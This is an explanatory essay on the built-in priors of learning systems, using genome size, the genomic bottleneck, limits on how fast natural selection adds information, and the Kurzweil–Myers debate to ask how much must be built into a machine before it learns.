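# What biology and evolution can tell us about the priors of learning systems

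## What is a learning system's prior, and what could biology say about it?

The prior of a learning system is the set of assumptions it has before it receives any data. Evolution shaped the priors of animals, while designers supply those of artificial neural networks, which are programs of many simple units whose connection strengths ("weights") change during training. Neuroscientists, computer scientists and forecasters have used facts about genomes, brains and evolution to argue about how much a machine needs built in before it starts to learn. They have also used these facts to estimate how long a program for intelligence has to be and how much computing power it takes to produce one.

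Newborn hoofed animals are the usual example of a strong prior. Many walk within an hour of birth. *Understanding Behavioural Development of Calves in Natural Settings to Inform Calf Management* (Whalin, Weary and von Keyserlingk, 2021) reports that wild bison calves try to stand about three minutes after birth and succeed, on average, after 11 minutes.

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk from scratch. It moved its joints at random for the first minute, then shuffled slowly backwards. After about five minutes it inched forward, and after ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance. It was walking in under 20 minutes.

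The two take about the same time, but the calf had months in the womb first. According to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, adult brain mass, rather than date of birth, predicts when a mammal takes its first unsupported step. Sheep and elk can run soon after birth because their mothers carry them for longer. Premature lambs fit this pattern. In *Experimental Modelling of the Consequences of Brief Late Gestation Asphyxia*, full-term lambs stood firmly after about 20 minutes and premature ones after about 48.

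Smith and colleagues also helped the robot by letting each joint move only within a narrow band around a standing pose. When they removed that limit in simulation, the simulated robot made no progress. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) set a harder task. Their robot started on its back, and its network had to learn from scratch how the robot's body responds to commands. The robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk within an hour. Its help came from the reward, the score the robot is trained to raise. Wu and colleagues built the reward from five terms, for being upright, for the position of the hips, shoulders and knees, and for forward speed. Each term counted only after the robot had largely satisfied the ones before it, so the reward guided the robot through the task in stages.

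A learner's **built-in prior**, also called its "inductive bias" in machine learning, is the set of assumptions it has before it sees any data. In a network, these assumptions come from the architecture (the pattern of connections), the starting weights and the learning rule. In a robot, they also come from its range of movement and its reward. Randomizing the starting weights removes only one of these sources.

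### Why every learner needs one

The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, uses a small puzzle: which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, from the rule 2n. But another rule fits the same four numbers:

2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

The added product is zero for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so both rules fit the first four numbers perfectly. At n = 5 the product is 24, and the second rule gives 10 + (4/3 × 24) = 42. Replacing 4/3 with another factor can make the fifth number anything, so we can't tell from the data which rule is right. A learner that answers 10 does so because of something it had before seeing the data, such as a preference for straight lines. That preference can be hard, so that the learner never considers a curve, or soft, so that it accepts a curve only when a straight line fits badly.

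David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, make the point general. If one averages over all possible problems and gives each of them the same weight, every learning algorithm predicts unseen cases equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings somebody guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Any rule whatever gets all three guesses right in exactly one history and all three wrong in exactly one. It makes one mistake in three histories and two mistakes in the other three. Its average error is therefore

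(0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2

which is what a coin would achieve. A rule that expects yesterday's breakfast again does no better than a rule that always expects the opposite.

This result depends entirely on the equal weighting, and Wolpert does not claim that this weighting describes the world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls the uniform average a tool for proofs and says he does not advocate it. He concludes from the theorems that a learner's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the problems it encounters.

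A related theorem covers search, where the aim is to find a good candidate among many rather than to predict. It matters for biology because natural selection is a search. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that for a finite set of problems, all search methods perform equally on average if and only if every problem is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reshuffling which candidate gets which score always produces another problem in the set. They add that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

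### The reply from real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, base the main reply on **description length**, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on has a short description however long it gets, because the formula i × (i + 2) generates every term. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

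Nearly all possible problems are patternless, so a uniform average over all problems is mostly an average over problems on which no method could succeed. Real data do have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and of several tables of data to far shorter lengths than random labels would allow.

They then looked for the same tendency in the learners. They gave image-recognition networks, whose wiring is designed for data in which neighbouring pixels are related, tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, treating each column as a pixel. The networks predicted well on new rows even though neighbouring columns in these tables have no special relation. They also had GPT-2, an early language model, generate sequences of ten binary symbols while its weights were still random. It produced sequences that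 repeat a short unit, such as 0101010101, far more often than irregular ones. Training on text strengthened this tendency.

This is good evidence that a network with random weights is not a blank slate, and that one fairly general preference can suit many kinds of data. It is less clear whether it refutes Wolpert. He had already considered earlier arguments from description length. He replied that they assume a world that favours short programs and then show that learners with the same preference do well in it, which is consistent with his theorems. He adds, about search, that showing the world is non-uniform does not by itself tell anyone which method to use. Goldblum and colleagues go further by measuring the direction in which real data depart from uniformity, but they do so on datasets they chose.

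Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the uniform average for a different reason. Under it, no number of past examples can change the odds on the next one, so using it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to start from that assumption. They do accept the weaker claim that any fixed rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. In their view, a learning method can be justified only relative to a chosen set of assumptions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a preference for simple explanations has no absolute justification either.

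All parties therefore accept that a learner that works from data alone needs some prior. The theorems don't specify how large this prior must be or what it must contain. It could be a mild preference for short descriptions or detailed wiring for legs and eyes. We need evidence to determine which a given task requires, and animals are one source of it.

### The designer's question and the forecaster's

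"Prior" can also refer to a **forecaster's prior**, which is what a person believes about how intelligence works, or what it takes to build it, before looking at a particular machine. Someone who thinks intelligence rests on a few general principles will interpret a new result differently from someone who thinks it is a large collection of special skills.

Biological arguments often address both questions at once. Zador advises designers to study the wiring rules of brains and to try similar constraints in networks. In the same article, he also forecasts that scaling up the methods of 2019 alone probably would not reach the intelligence of a dog, a mouse or even a spider, and that once a machine matches a mouse, human intelligence might be only a small step further.

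The advice and the forecasts need different support. A designer can test the advice by building one network with the borrowed structure and another without it, then comparing them. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image, were partly inspired by the visual system, and engineers could judge them by their results without knowing how long evolution took to produce an eye. A forecast about a machine that nobody has built can't be tested this way. The forecaster has to argue, with little evidence, that what held for brains will hold for machines. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, admits that he is reasoning from "a sample size of one", since nature is the only system that has produced human-like intelligence.

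A fact can also matter a lot for one question and hardly at all for the other. If evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to get from the first vertebrates to humans, a forecaster may want to consider that, but it doesn't help a designer decide what to build.

### Outer search, lifetime learning and culture

An adult animal's knowledge comes from both evolution and its own experience, which Zador describes as two nested loops. In the outer loop, natural selection keeps the genomes of animals that leave more offspring, and it has acted on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. This is an example of **outer search**, the general name for the process that shapes a learner before it learns. The inner loop is **lifetime learning**, the changes that experience makes in one brain between birth and death. Hannun estimates that evolution has lasted about a billion times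 longer than childhood, nearly four billion years compared with a few.

Evolution, the outer loop, must pass what it has found to the next animal largely through the genome, which in humans holds at most about a gigabyte by Zador's count. Not everything that appears after birth is learned. Human babies take 9 to 18 months to walk, and *The Role of Walking Experience in the Emergence of Gait Harmony* attributes the development of walking to both the continuing growth of the nervous system and the child's own practice.

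The third source is **culture**, which is what animals learn from others by watching, imitation or teaching and, among humans, through writing. It needs no change in the genome, and the learner doesn't have to discover everything alone. Whalin and colleagues give a simple example, lambs that avoid the plants their mothers avoid. A lamb that had to test each plant itself might die from eating a poisonous one.

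Machines have counterparts to all three, though people disagree about how to match them up. Engineers carry out the outer search, with help from automated tuning. Hannun sees a lineage in research papers and software, where some architectures and training methods persist and change while others disappear. Zador argues that training on data corresponds to more than lifetime learning, because a network that starts from random weights has to extract from its data what an animal gets from evolution and experience together. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name as "supervised learning". Culture enters through the data, since a language model trains on text that people wrote.

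### Units

Description length, as defined above, is measured in bits. Any working program for a thing sets an upper limit on its description length, because the shortest program cannot be longer. Lower limits are much harder to obtain, because beyond a certain size nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. Changing the programming language changes the description length by at most a constant that does not depend on the thing described.

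A **FLOP** is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure the total work of training a system ("training compute") in FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^21 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. An **order of magnitude** is a factor of ten, so Hannun's factor of a billion is nine orders of magnitude. Estimates from biology can be uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so the exponent usually matters more than the digits in front of it.

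The table lists the main inferences that people draw from biology, with the quantity that each would limit if it held.

| Inference from | Starting fact | What it would bound | Whose question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A human genome holds far fewer bits than a full list of the brain's connections | The description length of what evolution built into the brain | Designer and forecaster |
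| Inborn knowledge | Some animals stand, walk or hunt soon after birth | The least that a machine's built-in prior must contain if it is to learn as quickly | Designer |
| Ease of discovery | Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight | The search effort that engineers need to find a comparable design | Forecaster |
| Computing power | A brain, and evolution as a whole, performed a finite amount of computation | The FLOP per second needed to run a human-level system, and the FLOP needed to train it | Forecaster |
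| Course of development | Brains mature on a schedule, and a child learns from a few years of experience | The amount of data and training that a machine needs after its design is fixed | Designer and forecaster |

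## How much information can a genome pass on to a brain?

The genome carries most of what evolution has built into a brain. It consists of DNA, a long chain of base pairs in which each position holds one of four letters, A, C, G or T. Choosing one letter out of four takes two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, so it can hold at most

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits

which is 775 megabytes, somewhat below Zador's rounded figure of a gigabyte. A person carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little.

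The **genome bound** is the claim that whatever evolution built into the brain fits into the genome's 775 megabytes. The genome also has to specify the liver, the skeleton and the immune system, and much of it appears to have no function.

### How much of the genome has a function

According to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020), between half and two-thirds of human DNA consists of inactive transposable elements, stretches that once copied themselves from place to place. Biologists find the functional parts of the genome by looking for traces of selection. If a change at some position harms its carriers, they leave fewer offspring and the change tends to disappear. Functional positions therefore vary less between species than others.

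In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) applied this idea to insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters. In DNA without a function, these mutations fall more or less at random, so the distances between them follow a predictable distribution. When they lined up the genomes of pairs of mammals, they found many more long stretches without insertions or deletions than chance would produce. From this excess they estimated that selection currently protects 8.2% of the human genome (range 7.1% to 9.2%), or about 250 million positions. At two bits each, these positions hold about 63 megabytes.

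The estimate of how much of the human genome is functional depends heavily on which species it is compared with. Only 2.2% of the human genome has stayed under selection in both humans and mice since their lines separated. Non-coding DNA gains and loses functions so quickly that about half of what is functional today has changed status within roughly 130 million years.

Newer estimates are similar or somewhat higher. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports that a comparison of 240 placental mammals gave at least 11.6% of the genome, or 332 million positions, which could hold 83 megabytes. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used variation among living people to estimate that about 9% of mutations outside protein-coding DNA are harmful, or 7.7% after correcting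 for a bias they found when testing their method on simulated genomes.

The ENCODE project, a large survey of biochemical activity in the human genome, classed 80% of it as functional. It counted any stretch of DNA that cells copy into RNA or that certain proteins attach to, whether or not a change there would affect the person.

The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur argued in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2017) that a share that high is impossible. New mutations appear in every generation, and more of them are harmful if more of the genome is functional. Parents must have enough children to make up for those who die or fail to reproduce because of harmful mutations. Human fertility is limited, so the functional share must be too, and Graur put the limit at 25%. A university press release, *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported* (Kever),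 gives his likely range as 10% to 15%.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object that Graur compares the average person with somebody who has no harmful mutations. In their model, with 5% of the genome functional, the chance of having none is about e^−320, so no such person will ever exist. They instead compare the average person with the fittest person likely to occur among a billion. If a quarter of the genome is functional and two copies of a harmful mutation lower fitness by 1%, this person has to be 2.7 times as fit as the average. Somebody with no harmful mutations would have to be about 3,000 times as fit. They conclude that the fertility argument probably doesn't set a low limit on how much of the genome is functional, but they make no claim about the true share. The estimates from comparing species don't rely on Graur's argument, so this objection doesn't affect them.

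The figures of 63 and 83 megabytes are rough estimates because they count two bits for each protected position. Only the figure of 775 megabytes is a firm limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that protected positions probably hold less than two bits on average, because several different sequences would often do the same job. They add that regions where selection is too weak to detect could still hold considerable information in total, spread thinly over many positions.

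### The cost of listing every connection

A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least 10^3 connections, which makes 10^14 connections in all. The simplest complete description names the target of each one. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the list needs

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Counting only 8.2% of the genome raises the factor to about seven million. This mismatch is called the **genomic bottleneck**.

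Zador describes the gap as at least six orders of magnitude. His figures above give slightly less, about 5.8, although he notes that recording the strength of each connection would add a few bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) count only the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, with about 10^10 neurons, and put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude.

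A more compact list doesn't help much. The order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves about 8.5 bits per connection. The remaining 28 bits per connection still add up to about 450,000 times what the genome can hold. If the wiring has no pattern, no method of listing the connections can make them fit in the genome.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome of 10^8 base pairs can hold 2 × 10^8 bits. A table with one yes-or-no entry for every ordered pair of neurons has 302 × 302, or about 91,000, entries, so the genome has room for more than 2,000 such tables. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain, as one would expect if genes fix it closely. But the worm, too, has to grow its circuit from a single cell, and the fact that a complete table would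 fit does not show that its DNA contains one.

The human genome is about 30 times as large as that of the worm C. elegans, but the human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons. With a thousand connections per neuron, the entire human genome could list every connection in a brain of at most about 340,000 neurons. It can only specify the wiring of a larger brain with a description shorter than a full list.

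### Rules for growing circuits

The genome must therefore hold rules for growing a brain. A rule can be far shorter than a description of the structure it produces. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which can wire a grid of any size.

Real development uses richer rules. Neurons carry molecular markers on their surfaces that guide growing nerve fibres to their destinations, so one rule can cover every cell with a given marker. Many brain regions consist of similar columns, so the same instructions can be reused. Some structures also organize themselves through activity. In the visual cortex, for example, columns of neurons that respond to edges at the same angle can form from simple rules about how activity changes the connections between neurons.

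These examples show how a small genome can produce a large brain, but they don't fully explain how it can produce particular abilities. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that stereotyped modules cannot directly encode specialized knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of a fox. They developed a compression algorithm, named after the bottleneck, to look for short rules that produce networks with specific skills.

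We also can't infer from the bottleneck alone how much an animal has to learn. The exact wiring of an adult brain reflects repeated patterns, accidents of growth and years of experience, as well as the genome. The figure of 3.7 × 10^15 bits is for listing all of that wiring, and most of the detail may not matter for behaviour. A short set of rules could produce a brain that works at birth or one that can do almost nothing without experience.

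Evolution could also have given humans a larger genome. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as large as ours, so he suggests that a tight limit may be an advantage because it favours general wiring rules over detailed ones. But a larger genome can pass more information to the brain only if selection can fill it with information and protect that information from mutation.

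### How fast selection can add information

Selection works through some individuals dying or having fewer offspring than others, and a population can withstand only a limited number of these losses. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane developed this argument in 1957 in *The cost of natural selection*.

In the simplest case, each individual has one copy of a gene. A new variant appears, and carriers of the old one leave a fraction s fewer surviving offspring. When the new variant has reached frequency p, selection removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population in each generation, and p rises by about s × p(1 − p). Adding up the losses from the starting frequency p0 until the new variant has replaced the old one gives

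total cost = ∫ dp/p = ln(1/p0)

The total number of deaths does not depend on the strength of selection, s. Strong selection requires many deaths per generation for a short time, and weak selection requires few for a long time. For a variant that starts as one copy among 20,000, the total is about ten times the size of the population. In animals with two copies of each gene, it is about twice as much if one copy of the variant gives half the benefit, and more if only animals with two copies of the variant benefit.

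Suppose that one replacement, or "substitution", requires deaths equal to 30 times the population, and that selection can remove a tenth of each generation. One substitution then uses up 300 generations' worth of these deaths. Several substitutions can proceed at the same time, but they have to share the same supply of deaths.

In 1961, Motoo Kimura calculated how many bits of information a population gains from its losses to selection. Without selection, a variant at frequency p0 eventually takes over with probability p0. If selection makes this outcome certain, it contributes log2(1/p0) bits, or about 14 for one copy among 20,000. The information gained therefore grows with the losses. In the one-copy case, a population that loses a tenth of each generation to selection gains at most 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.14 bits per generation.

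Robert Worden reached a similar result in 1995 for populations that reproduce sexually. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates the limit as typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. The limit applies separately to each part of an animal and depends on the selection pressure on that part, so only selection that acts on the brain would count toward the brain's limit.

#### What recombination changes

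Haldane's sum counts the deaths needed for each substitution separately. In practice, one death can remove many inferior variants at once if the animal carried them all. The physicist David MacKay modeled this possibility in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*.

In MacKay's model, an individual's fitness is the number of favourable variants it carries across G sites in its genome. The population produces twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half live. Without recombination (the mixing of two parents' genes), offspring differ from their parents only through new mutations, and the population gains at most about one bit per generation.

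Recombination produces far more variation. If half of all variants are favourable and the sites mix freely, the number of favourable variants per offspring follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √G/2. The better half of the offspring average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping only that half adds about 0.4√G favourable variants per generation. For 5 × 10^8 sites that is about 9,000, although the gains shrink as fewer unfavourable variants remain.

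The model's assumptions are generous. It assumes that neighbouring sites mix freely, but real chromosomes pass on their genes in long blocks. It also assumes that both variants remain available at every site. With so many sites, the advantage of any one variant is below one in 10,000, and in a population of 10,000 chance would affect whether it spreads or disappears about as much as selection does.

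#### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues take chance into account from the start. They compare how a population would evolve with selection and without it. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without, the information that selection has contributed is

D = Σ ψ(u) log2[ψ(u)/φ(u)]

D is zero if selection makes no difference, and two bits if selection guarantees a DNA letter that would otherwise have had a one-in-four chance of appearing.

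Their measure of cost is the variation in fitness within the population. If x is the share of individuals with a given genotype and w is their expected number of offspring relative to the average, the cost in one generation is

C = Σ x w log2 w

with the sum over all genotypes. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information gained in one generation cannot exceed

k × N × C

where N is the population size and C is the expected cost. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection influences the choice of both parents. The proof covers several standard models of reproduction, and it allows for recombination and for competition between different mutations.

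The factor N makes this bound much looser than Kimura's or Worden's. The parents of each new individual are drawn separately, and selection can slightly bias every draw. Hledík and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variant that starts as one copy in a population of 100 individuals. Without selection, its chance of taking over is 1 in 100. If only its carrier may reproduce, the variant takes over at once, and the population gains log2(100), or 6.6 bits. The cost is also 6.6, so the gain is one bit per unit of cost. Kimura and Worden found this limit because they left chance out of their calculations. If selection only slightly raises the variant's chances, the population can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost.

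Each variant then contributes very little, so it is efficient to spread information over many sites. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites, where each favourable variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection stored only about 0.09 bits at each site but 88 bits in total, and the cost of selection was 0.0012 per generation.

#### Keeping what selection has written

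Mutation damages information in the genome, and selection has to remove the damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses this to derive a limit on how much information selection can maintain. Mammals make about one copying error per 10^8 bases in each generation. If each harmful mutation takes one death to remove, selection can protect about 10^8 bases, or 25 megabytes. The post also argues that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation.

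The estimate of 250 million protected positions by Rands and colleagues is already two and a half times this ceiling. Hledík and colleagues explain why it can fail. Limits of this type, which allow a total of roughly 1/μ functional sites in the genome, where μ is the mutation rate per site, are relevant mainly to organisms without recombination. With recombination and weak selection, a population can maintain up to

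N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)]

bits per unit of cost. For N = 10,000 and μ = 1.2 × 10^−8 this is about 8 × 10^11, while strong selection on each site would maintain only about 6 × 10^7. Genes that sit close together or depend on one another make the task harder, and Hledík and colleagues do not claim to know how much any real genome holds. Their result suggests that the size of the genome may be a tighter limit than the cost of maintaining it.

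### The human line since the split from chimpanzees

If the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 6 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, the human line has had 240,000 generations. At 300 generations per substitution, this allows

240,000 / 300 = 800 substitutions

Each change fixes a single DNA letter if it is a point mutation, so together they amount to at most 1,600 bits of sequence, or 200 bytes. The other models give very different estimates for the same period.

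| Model | Assumption | Gain per generation | Limit over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 300 generations per substitution | 1/300 of a substitution | 800 substitutions |
| Kimura | A tenth of each generation dies through selection | 0.14 bits | About 35,000 bits (4 kilobytes) |
| MacKay, without recombination | The better half of the offspring survive | About 1 bit | About 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) |
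| MacKay, with recombination | 5 × 10^8 freely mixing sites | About 9,000 favourable variants at first | All the sites |
| Hledík and colleagues | N = 10,000, k = 2, C = 0.03 | 600 bits | 1.4 × 10^8 bits (18 megabytes) |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing. Kimura, for example, counts how unlikely a new variant was to take over the population, which gives about 14 bits per substitution, while the finished sequence can hold at most two. That difference is small compared with the range of the results.

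Hledík and colleagues use the values in the last row for humans. They calculate that a million generations could add 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity, but they think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changes in the environment may have reversed earlier gains. A cost of 0.03 is modest, though, since it requires the fittest genotype in the population to have at least about 2% more offspring than the average.

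Some evidence suggests that human DNA is suited to weak selection, the efficient kind. Di and colleagues found that 79% to 85% of harmful mutations outside protein-coding DNA are weakly harmful, reducing fitness by between 1 part in 100,000 and 1 part in 1,000. In a population of 10,000, selection counts as weak here when the effect is well below 1 part in 10,000, so part of this range qualifies.

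The figure of 800 is therefore a poor basis for arguing that the human brain can differ only slightly from a chimpanzee's, because it assumes that each substitution requires its full amount of selection separately from the others. The difference may still be small, since 18 megabytes is only an upper limit, but the speed of selection doesn't require it to be. Zador has other reasons for thinking that human intelligence was a short step for evolution. He points out that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and that there is no evidence that their brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

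Comparing the two genomes doesn't provide an easy answer either because, as Ponting observes, genome sequences alone reveal little about what makes each species distinctive. During those 240,000 generations, selection also acted on traits related to disease, diet and climate, and nobody knows what share of it acted on the brain.

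## Does a small genome show that intelligence has a short description?

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, yet people grow from genomes and learn to speak, read and do physics. Some writers conclude that a program for intelligence could be short as well. Their argument has four steps:

1. The genome specifies the brain.
2. The genome is small. It holds at most 775 megabytes, and selection protects only about a tenth of it.
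3. A computer program can do the genome's work without being much longer.
4. A program for a human-level learner therefore need be no longer than the genome.

Critics usually attack the first step. The third often goes unstated, and it is just as open to doubt.

### Kurzweil's estimate and Myers's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put forward the best-known version in 2010. According to Gizmodo's *Reverse Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, he estimated that about 800 million bytes of DNA would compress to about 50 million. He assigned half of this, 25 million bytes, to the brain, which is equivalent to a million lines of code at 25 bytes per line. Terry Sejnowski, head of a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

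These figures are rough. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil put the compressed genome at only 12 million bytes. His later figure happens to be close to the 63 megabytes that the protected part of the genome can hold, but he reached it by removing repetition, not by looking for traces of selection. The genome also can't be divided cleanly between the brain and the rest of the body, because many genes work in both, but this matters less because counting everything would only double his total.

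The biologist P. Z. Myers rejected the first step outright in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. In his view, the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and the brain's design emerges only as billions of cells interact during development. He wrote, "The genome is not the program; it's the data," and regarded development as the program.

One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. He writes that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes, which is absurdly little for a protein with such complicated effects. But each amino acid takes three DNA letters, at two bits per letter, so the DNA that encodes RHEB can hold 184 × 3 × 2 = 1,104 bits, or 138 bytes. Myers seems to have applied Kurzweil's average compression, a factor of 16, to a single protein. Much of the genome's repetition lies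 in its transposable elements, so there is no reason to expect one gene to shrink by the same factor.

RHEB better shows how hard the genome is to understand. It activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, which biologists discovered by experiment rather than by reading the sequence. Kurzweil could accept all of that. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both men agree nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by examining the genome. Kurzweil said he had cited the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code.

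### Can development add information?

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, objected more generally that the amount of information that starts a process doesn't limit the complexity of the result if later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and then claims that creating operating systems and games takes little information.

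Whether the objection works depends on where the later information comes from. If a process follows fixed rules, the seed and the rules together completely describe the result, however intricate it looks. A video game, for example, can generate an entire landscape from a short seed. But a player who wants a particular arrangement of hills that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try about 2^100 seeds to find it. Complicated rules make the outcome hard to predict, but they don't make an arbitrary seed likely to produce a useful design.

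Development can therefore give the brain a longer description than the genome only by drawing on something else:

description length of a newborn's brain ≤ genome + decoder + surroundings + chance

The "decoder" here is everything besides DNA that turns DNA into an animal, including the egg cell and the laws of chemistry. This sum is the same whether the genome is a program or, as Myers says, data, because a description has to include both the instructions and the data they work on.

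Chance accounts for much of the detail in a brain. Myers observes that pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, share a general form but differ individually. The genome doesn't specify these differences, and he argues that a brain made of identical neurons would not work. But a program for building a brain doesn't have to list differences that arise by chance. The instruction to toss a coin a million times is short, even though the record of the results is long. If almost any random set of variations gives a working brain, the program needs only an instruction to vary the neurons and a source of random numbers.

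Reproducing a particular person's brain would also require a record of the chance outcomes that shaped it. Myers is right that uniform modules could not reproduce Kurzweil's own brain, but Kurzweil's argument is about producing a working brain, and many different brains work.

### How much does the egg cell add?

DNA does nothing on its own. *What Is a Genome?* notes that researchers who built synthetic genomes still had to transplant them into existing cells. Cells also inherit structures that DNA cannot produce by itself. According to *Extended evolutionary psychology*, most organelles and cell membranes act as templates for new copies of themselves. *A “poly-matter network” conception of biological inheritance* cites the biologist Alfonso Martinez Arias, who compares the genome to a hardware store catalogue. Cells order parts from it, but it contains no plan for assembling them.

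In *Biophysics and systems biology*, the physiologist Denis Noble (2010) thinks the inheritance outside DNA is "very substantial", though hard to calculate because it is analogue, consisting of continuous shapes and quantities rather than a string of letters. He suggests that the program, if there is one, is spread over the DNA and the cell that reads it. As evidence, he cites attempts to clone an animal by placing its DNA in the egg of another species. Almost none of the embryos reached adulthood. In the one success he knew of, carp DNA in a goldfish egg, the egg influenced the fish's form.

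These experiments show that an egg and a genome have to match, but not how many bits the egg contributes. The wrong house key fails completely, even though the shape of a key holds very little information.

*Integrating genetic and nongenetic drivers of somatic evolution during carcinogenesis* cites work from the 1950s by the biophysicist Harold Morowitz, who calculated that describing the three-dimensional structure of a single *E. coli* bacterium takes about 2 × 10^11 bits. Its genome can store 10^7 bits, so the cell appears to hold 20,000 times as much information as its DNA.

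This figure is far too high as a measure of the decoder. A human egg is about a tenth of a millimetre across and has roughly half a million times the volume of the bacterium. At the same density of information, it would take 10^17 bits to describe, more than the complete list of the brain's connections. Most of that detail is about the positions of individual molecules, which move constantly while the cell goes on working. The decoder includes only the details that must be right for a working brain to develop, and Morowitz's figure doesn't separate them from the rest.

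#### Information from protein folding

*How Does Genetic Information Enable Life?* (Gatenby, 2026) presents a newer argument for a large decoder. A chain of amino acids can often fold into several stable shapes, of which only one may be useful. The cell's ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and its chaperones, which are proteins that help other proteins fold, help steer the chain into the useful shape. If that shape would arise with probability p without this help, Gatenby counts a gain of log(1/p). A chain with eight equally likely shapes would gain log2(8) = 3 bits.

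But the folding machinery consists largely of molecules that the genome encodes, including 80 ribosomal proteins in humans by Gatenby's count, so the genome's 775 megabytes already include the information in them. The same machinery also folds many chains, so a description of the cell needs to include it only once. Adding three bits for every chain would count the same information repeatedly.

The mother's body made the whole egg, and her genome encodes most of the tools her body used to make it. As a decoder, the egg therefore adds only what her genome doesn't encode, such as membranes that can only be copied from an existing membrane.

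#### Why cells need digital inheritance

An argument that *Life's Late Digital Revolution and Why It Matters* traces to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger also gives reason to doubt that much precise information passes outside DNA. Cells are so small that they contain only a few molecules of some essential chemicals. If a cell has four molecules of one kind, and each goes to either daughter cell at random when the cell divides, one daughter will get none with probability 2 × (1/2)^4, or one in eight. With many such chemicals, inheritance by quantity alone would soon fail, so complex organisms need digital inheritance, in which a molecule like DNA stores information as a sequence of separate units. The argument doesn't rule out that organisms also inherit some information through chemical quantities, but it suggests that information stored in quantities of rare molecules would soon be lost.

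Animals do pass on some information without changing the DNA sequence. Noble describes rats that live in colonies safe from predators and groom their young a lot. The grooming leaves chemical marks on the DNA in one region of the young rats' brains, and these marks make them more likely to groom their own young. But this signal distinguishes little more than safety from danger, so it carries only a few bits. Noble notes that researchers had so far found the effect in one gene and one brain region.

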